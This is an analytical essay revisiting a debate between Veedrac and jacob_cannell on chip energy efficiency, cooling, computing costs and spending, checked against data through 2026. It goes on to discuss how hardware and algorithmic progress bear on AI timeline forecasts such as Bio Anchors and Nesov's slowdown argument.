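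Veedrac replied that GPUs run at a very inefficient point on their power curve. Power is proportional to voltage squared times frequency, so it grows with the cube of frequency if voltage has to rise in step. A chip with twice as many transistors could stay within the same power limit by running 21% slower and still do about 1.6 times as much work. Nvidia already sold the same dies in desktop cards and, at lower power, in laptops, where they did more work per joule. Veedrac also denied that the separate units had to take turns. Nvidia added them because a specialised circuit needs fewer transistors and less energy for its task.

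jacob_cannell answered that clock speeds had barely changed in years and would probably stay fixed, in which case doubling the transistors doubles the power. Veedrac still considered them adjustable, but conceded that the available gain was limited and that exponential growth would soon use it up.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study of the standard type of chip circuitry, put today's voltage at roughly 0.7 volts and cited an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5. By the cube rule, lowering the voltage to 0.5 volts would let a chip run 2.7 times as many transistors on the same power and do twice as much work. That covers about one and a half doublings of density, or less than four years at the historical pace. The real gain would be smaller, since circuits slow down more than proportionally at low voltages and the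 buyer would have to pay for the extra silicon. Veedrac's reply was sound for 2021, but lowering the voltage only postpones the problem jacob_cannell raised.

Nvidia's later chips support parts of both positions. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B200, announced in 2024, the number of transistors rose 3.9-fold, to 208 billion, and peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 7.2-fold. The extra transistors were clearly in use, which counts against the idea that most of them would have to stay switched off. But power also rose 2.5-fold, from 400 to 1,000 watts, because efficiency improved much more slowly than speed. Data centres installed more powerful cooling to handle the extra heat.

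Heat becomes a much bigger problem when chips have many layers of logic. The B200 gives off its 1,000 watts from two dies of around 800 mm² each. If each layer of Veedrac's imagined 100-layer block gave off as much heat per unit area, the block would give off about 56 kilowatts from a volume smaller than a teaspoon. Veedrac proposed running coolant through channels inside the chip, which engineers had already demonstrated, and argued that cooling was no physical barrier because "the ocean makes a good heatsink". Even if cooling the block is physically possible, that doesn't make it practical.

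Memory is easier to stack because a computer uses only a small part of it at any moment. 권 (2026), in *안현 SK하이닉스 사장 "3D 적층 D램·HBF로 AI 메모리 병목 해결"*, reported that SK hynix is developing DRAM stacked directly on a GPU, with tens of times as many connections as HBM. Veedrac imagined a similar design using NRAM instead of DRAM. SK hynix still needs packaging that can remove the processor's heat.

### Is electricity the main cost?

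jacob_cannell also expected the cost of computing to depend mostly on energy efficiency. Veedrac thought electricity was a significant cost, but smaller than the hardware. As an example, jacob_cannell used an RTX 3090 mining cryptocurrency, which earned about $8 a day and needed $1 of electricity and $1 of cooling. That put energy at a quarter of the total, or about half for an older card. Veedrac doubted that mining was a good guide and noted that Google claimed to spend only about a tenth as much energy on cooling as on computing.

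Ho and colleagues' figures support Veedrac's view. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. Running it at 700 watts for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $3,000, or a tenth of the purchase price. Cooling would add between $300 and $3,000, depending on whose ratio is right. Memory prices have risen since 2023, making hardware an even larger share of the cost.

Energy still matters in the long run. Even if H100s were free, their owners would have to pay for electricity, so by the same figures computing would become only about 11 times cheaper. Much of the H100's $30,000 price is Nvidia's profit. Ho and colleagues note that electricity costs are becoming comparable to the cost of making specialised chips, so stronger competition alone could make energy a major expense.

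### Grading the forecast

jacob_cannell gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. The tenfold gain consisted of roughly a doubling from better manufacturing and a fivefold gain from better circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers. Veedrac claimed to be more pessimistic, at least if one ignored changes in chip architecture. Even transistor density wouldn't rise tenfold in six years on its old trend, and the energy used per switch improves more slowly than density.

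In the retrospective, Veedrac asked the AI model Claude to check jacob_cannell's forecast. Claude estimated a 2.9-fold gain so far in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and about eightfold by 2028 if growth continued at that rate. These estimates are hard to reconcile. If "so far" means the end of 2025, growth that fast must have started between mid-2022 and late 2023, after the forecast was made. If growth started in late 2021, the same 2.9-fold gain would lead to only a five- to sevenfold gain by 2028.

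Nvidia's published specifications suggest where the estimate came from. The table shows peak speeds divided by maximum power.

| Chip | Announced | Trillion 16-bit operations per joule | Trillion 8-bit operations per joule | Trillion 4-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 3.1 (integers only) |
| H100 | March 2022 | 1.41 | 2.8 | not supported |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

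From the A100 to the B200, efficiency rose 2.9-fold at every precision. At that pace, efficiency would rise about eightfold between May 2020 and the start of 2028, which matches Claude's extrapolation. But this calculation starts a year and a half before the forecast and leaves out the time between the B200's announcement and the retrospective.

At equal precision, jacob_cannell's tenfold gain looks unlikely. It would require a chip 3.5 times as efficient as the B200 by 2028. Ho and colleagues cite a longer trend in which GPUs' efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, efficiency would rise five- or sixfold between late 2021 and 2028.

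The gain is larger, though still far short of a hundredfold, if 4-bit operations count. The B200 does 11.5 times as many of them per joule as the A100 does 16-bit operations. This comparison is defensible because jacob_cannell explicitly relied on low-precision circuits, and AI developers do benefit when a model works well with 4-bit numbers. But a 4-bit multiplication is a much smaller task. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy a multiplication needs scales with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit one should need only a sixteenth as much as a 16-bit one.

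### How much room is left?

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit by adding up the two main ways a chip uses energy during an operation:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is for switching transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N the number of switches. The second is for charging the wires between them, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing a bit at room temperature, and a reliable switch needs at least ten times that. The paper gives each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and samples many combinations.

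Their central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency and about 130 times the B200's, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. A 130-fold gain is seven doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, that would take until about 2043.

The model leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory. Reading a bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80, over a hundred times what an H100 uses for an average 16-bit operation. This supports jacob_cannell's point that moving data uses more energy than switching transistors. Chips can reduce this energy use by reusing each number many times, or by placing memory closer to the processor, as SK hynix plans to do.

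jacob_cannell later argued in *Brain Efficiency* that much less room is left. GPUs in 2021 used about a hundred times the theoretical minimum energy for their transistors, and including the wires brought them closer to ten times. The post expected transistor density to rise another hundredfold but energy efficiency less than tenfold, leading to dark silicon or "crazy cooling designs".

The two estimates differ mainly because only Ho and colleagues let designers simplify the chip's logic. jacob_cannell asked how little energy a chip could use while doing the same logic at the same speed. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 has around ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Removing the extra transistors would save a lot of energy, but would also limit what the chip could do.

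*Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain, too, is close to the physical limits, so machines would use up most of the possible hardware gains just to match it. Veedrac called the post technically excellent but thought it "overstates the domain it applies to". *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes its analysis of the brain's energy use. Another critic objected that the brain's size reflects the difficulty of cooling living tissue, which engineers don't have to do. Both energy estimates assume conventional chips, which lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible circuits could in principle recover much of it, but they are very hard to build.

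## How much computing power can money buy, and what does that mean for AI timelines?

Even if chips stop getting cheaper, AI developers can get more computing power by buying more of them. Veedrac imagined a $10 billion project to train a single model. At the 2021 price of about $20,000 per wafer, $2 billion would buy 100,000 wafers, enough for 100,000 of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, and leave $8 billion for the rest of the machines. Cerebras had talked about using only 1,000 of these processors to train a model almost 600 times the size of GPT-3 in a year, if nine tenths of the model's connections could be left out.

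Veedrac argued that such sums were available, since NASA had spent well over $40 billion on its Space Launch System rocket and the accompanying capsule and ground equipment, and Elon Musk had about $300 billion.

Some of the essay's figures are imprecise. The budget comes to $100,000 per machine, of which the wafer is 20%, though Veedrac gives 10%. Veedrac also wrote that a $12 billion factory could make the wafers in half a month, but the $12 billion factory TSMC announced for Arizona in 2020 was planned to make 20,000 wafers a month, so it would need five months.

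The larger problem is the $8 billion for everything else. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that a training system with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs cost $4–5 billion in 2024, including networking and buildings. At that price, $10 billion bought 200,000 to 250,000 GPUs. A Cerebras wafer has the area of about 56 H100s, so Veedrac's machine would contain as much silicon as 5.6 million GPUs, roughly 25 times what buyers got for the same money. Nvidia's profit explains part of the difference, but Nesov calculates that removing profit margins would cut the cost of a whole system by 60% at most, which would still leave a tenfold gap.

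Veedrac was more accurate about how large a machine people would want to build. If each wafer were as fast as the A100s that would fit in its area, the imaginary machine would do about 1.7 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, at a cost of $22–28 billion.

### Could so many chips work together?

A hundred thousand processors are useful for training one model only if they can exchange data quickly enough. Veedrac proposed arranging them in a grid where each communicates mainly with its neighbours. Each layer of a neural network needs only the output of the one before, so a group of chips can hold one layer, pass its results to the next group and start on the next piece of data, like a station on an assembly line. This method is called pipeline parallelism.

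The essay's main example was Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla had just announced. Tesla's D1 chip could send 4 terabytes per second across each of its four edges, while all of an A100's links to other GPUs combined carried 0.6 terabytes per second. Tesla put 25 D1 chips in a 5 by 5 grid to form a "tile" and planned to connect 120 tiles. Each tile could send 9 terabytes per second in each direction. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each layer would take up about one tile. Veedrac then imagined 100 times as many tiles running a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. If that model had ten times as many layers, each layer would cover about ten tiles, and data would still travel only a short way. Even a 2-kilometre optical link between each layer and the next would add just 10 microseconds per layer, or 10 milliseconds for a network of 1,000 layers.

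These figures cover the time data takes to pass through the network once. Training repeats this millions of times, and each update to the model can't start until the previous one finishes. A bigger machine can process more examples per update, but beyond some point the extra examples add little. With 100,000 machines, some will also be broken at any given moment. The essay doesn't address either problem.

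Veedrac compared the communication delays in a brain with those in a computer limited only by the speed of light. The essay put the delay between neighbouring neurons at about a two-hundredth of a second. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so two phones in space, each simulating one neuron and connected by laser, would communicate more slowly than the neurons only if they were farther apart than that. That distance is close to the moon's radius, so Veedrac concluded that a computer would have to be about the size of the moon for its delays to put it at a disadvantage to a brain.

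A commenter objected that neurons in the cortex fire far less than 200 times per second, averaging about 0.16. Veedrac agreed and thought the higher figure was probably an average peak rate. But neither figure measures the delay between neurons. A signal typically takes around a millisecond to cross from one neuron to the next, which would reduce the limit to a few hundred kilometres. That is far larger than any data centre, so the conclusion still holds.

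This conclusion is weak, though. Two chips 1,500 kilometres apart would wait millions of clock cycles for each other's messages, so the computer would lose most of silicon's speed advantage whenever one step depended on another. The comparison also leaves out what the computer would cost, how to power and cool it, and whether anyone would know how to train an AI on it.

Dojo turned out to be a poor example. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac called Dojo's D1 chip a failure and regretted giving it so much emphasis, but did not explain why it failed, saying only that the reasons were funnier than one would guess. Companies have still built much larger systems in ways broadly compatible with the essay, mostly by enlarging them step by step and giving ordinary GPUs faster connections.

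### Spending in 2026

In a retrospective, Veedrac graded the claim that funding could grow "Yeah." According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or 74 of the $10 billion projects Veedrac imagined, though the money also pays for serving customers and for non-AI uses. The same companies spent about $410 billion in 2025.

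AI developers have also committed to very large amounts of spending. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $17 billion per quarter.

Money can't buy computing power faster than suppliers can deliver it. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year (*World Energy Outlook*, November 2026). It says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects some will never be built. Veedrac assumed that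 a rich enough buyer could get everything at roughly the going price. But when every large company is buying at once, some of the extra money only raises prices, as has happened with memory.

### Does a better hardware forecast give a better AI forecast?

The best-known attempt to turn hardware trends into a date for advanced AI was Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The estimates came from comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, or all the computation that animals' brains have done during evolution. Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much, using three growing quantities:

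effective compute = money spent × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Cotra assumed that it would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% per year. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets out of each operation. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles.

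A commenter on Veedrac's essay, who had written a series of posts about transformative AI and computing power, suggested that Veedrac improve on Cotra's 2.5-year figure, which Cotra had acknowledged a hardware specialist could easily do. Veedrac declined, because the range of possible spending was larger than the improvement hardware would make within the decade. A quick calculation supports this. Doubling price-performance every two years instead of every three makes less than a threefold difference by 2030, while budgets could differ by a factor of hundreds.

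Veedrac also doubted that longer-range forecasts would help. If existing kinds of neural network only need to reach about the scale of a brain, money can get them there without the hardware of the 2030s. If they need something more, nobody knows how much computation to aim for, so a hardware forecast can't provide a date.

Spending has grown faster than hardware has improved. Nesov estimates that the cost of a leading training system rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2026, while performance per dollar doubled.

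Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) checks Cotra's assumptions against newer data. Cotra's central forecast was the 2050s, which now looks too late. The report's figures for spending and price-performance were close to what happened. The big error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by 30% a year but which grew by about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year instead of 3.6-fold.

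Cotra had based the low figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. That is a gain of 68% a year, but Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the simple gains. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the model.

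This mattered so much more than hardware because the gap was so large. Alexander's review puts it at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. At constant growth of 3.6-fold per year, closing that gap takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold about 12. Raising only the growth of price-performance, from 1.32-fold to 1.4-fold, would have shortened the 22 years by about one.

The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's model as little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks AI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption hardly matters. But Nostalgebraist was right to add, almost in passing, that little evidence supported the algorithmic forecast.

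### What happens when spending stops growing?

Hardware matters much more if budgets reach a ceiling before AI becomes transformative. Nesov compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the system planned for Abilene in 2026. Computing power rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold per year, mostly because the cost of a system rises 2.35-fold per year. On that trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable.

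Once budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold per year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. Nesov adds that developers will run short of natural text to train on by about 2030, so each increase in computing power may help less than before.

A commenter reached a milder result by looking at supply, expecting chip production to grow 1.3-fold per year and computation per unit of chip area 1.2-fold. Nesov agreed that budgets might still grow by 10% a year. Combined with a 1.4-fold annual improvement in price-performance, that gives almost the same total growth, about 1.55-fold per year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

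| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and price-performance, as in 2022–2026 | 3.5× | 5.5 years |
| Price-performance, and budgets by 10% a year | 1.55× | 16 years |
| Price-performance alone, at Nesov's rate | 1.4× | 21 years |
| Price-performance alone, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32× | 25 years |

Even the slower rates may be too optimistic. Another commenter asked why price-performance should keep improving, since better chips have required ever more research, which chip companies fund from sales. If AI companies' chip purchases stop growing, research budgets will stop growing too, and hardware progress might nearly stop. Someone suggested that phone sales might bring in enough money to sustain the research. Nesov treated 1.4-fold as a starting point based on the long trend and accepted that the slowdown would be worse if the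 trend broke. The evidence on density and wafer prices suggests that further gains will have to come largely from chip design, packaging and lower profit margins, which can provide only a one-time gain.

Nesov states that the argument holds only if AI doesn't achieve transformative commercial success by about 2029. In the comments, Nesov estimated from the existing technology giants that a product mildly useful to everybody brings in on the order of $100 billion a year. AI that could do a large part of human work would be competing for tens of trillions.

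The condition looks less likely to hold now than it did in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it was a year earlier, and another quarter of growth at the latest rate, 47%, would bring it to about $100 billion a year. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they take in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). Even commercial success would only postpone the ceiling. If the four big companies' capital spending kept growing as fast as it did in 2026, it would reach nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP.

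### Algorithms against hardware

The times in the table leave out algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes about 3 years while budgets are growing quickly and 4.5 years after they level off. That slowdown would be much smaller than the change from 5.5 years to 16 without algorithmic progress.

Recent evidence from Anthropic supports giving algorithms this much weight. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also discloses that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had estimated that leading models already used about 3 × 10²⁶ in 2024, and that the Abilene system could train one with 4 × 10²⁷. In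 a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Even so, some models that advanced the frontier used far less computation than outsiders had assumed.

Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts. Nesov had worried that this mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Developers can therefore improve a model considerably without a larger initial training run, though these results don't settle where the abilities came from.

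Algorithms and hardware are harder to separate than the formula for effective compute suggests. An essay from the research group Epoch AI estimates that software progress is around tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. It attributes much of this to better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested this by training small models on combinations of methods and public datasets dating from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

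Some methods also bring large gains only on large machines. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer design behind modern language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from using more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as they probably do.

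Finding better algorithms also takes hardware, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding computing power and staff, algorithmic progress would slow to half its speed within two or three years.

If the shortest current forecasts are right, it hardly matters whether chips can keep shrinking into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. As recently as August, the group member who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds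 of AI that can replace the best researchers arriving before 2029. At 1.4-fold per year, price-performance would improve by less than 50% between the 2026 update and the end of 2027.

The group's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was very unsure, and would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

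In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments. The paper models the speed of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as much research labour with the same hardware makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. If that is roughly right, even AI that does its own research will need many more chips to make full use of its labour, though it can start with the chips companies are already buying.
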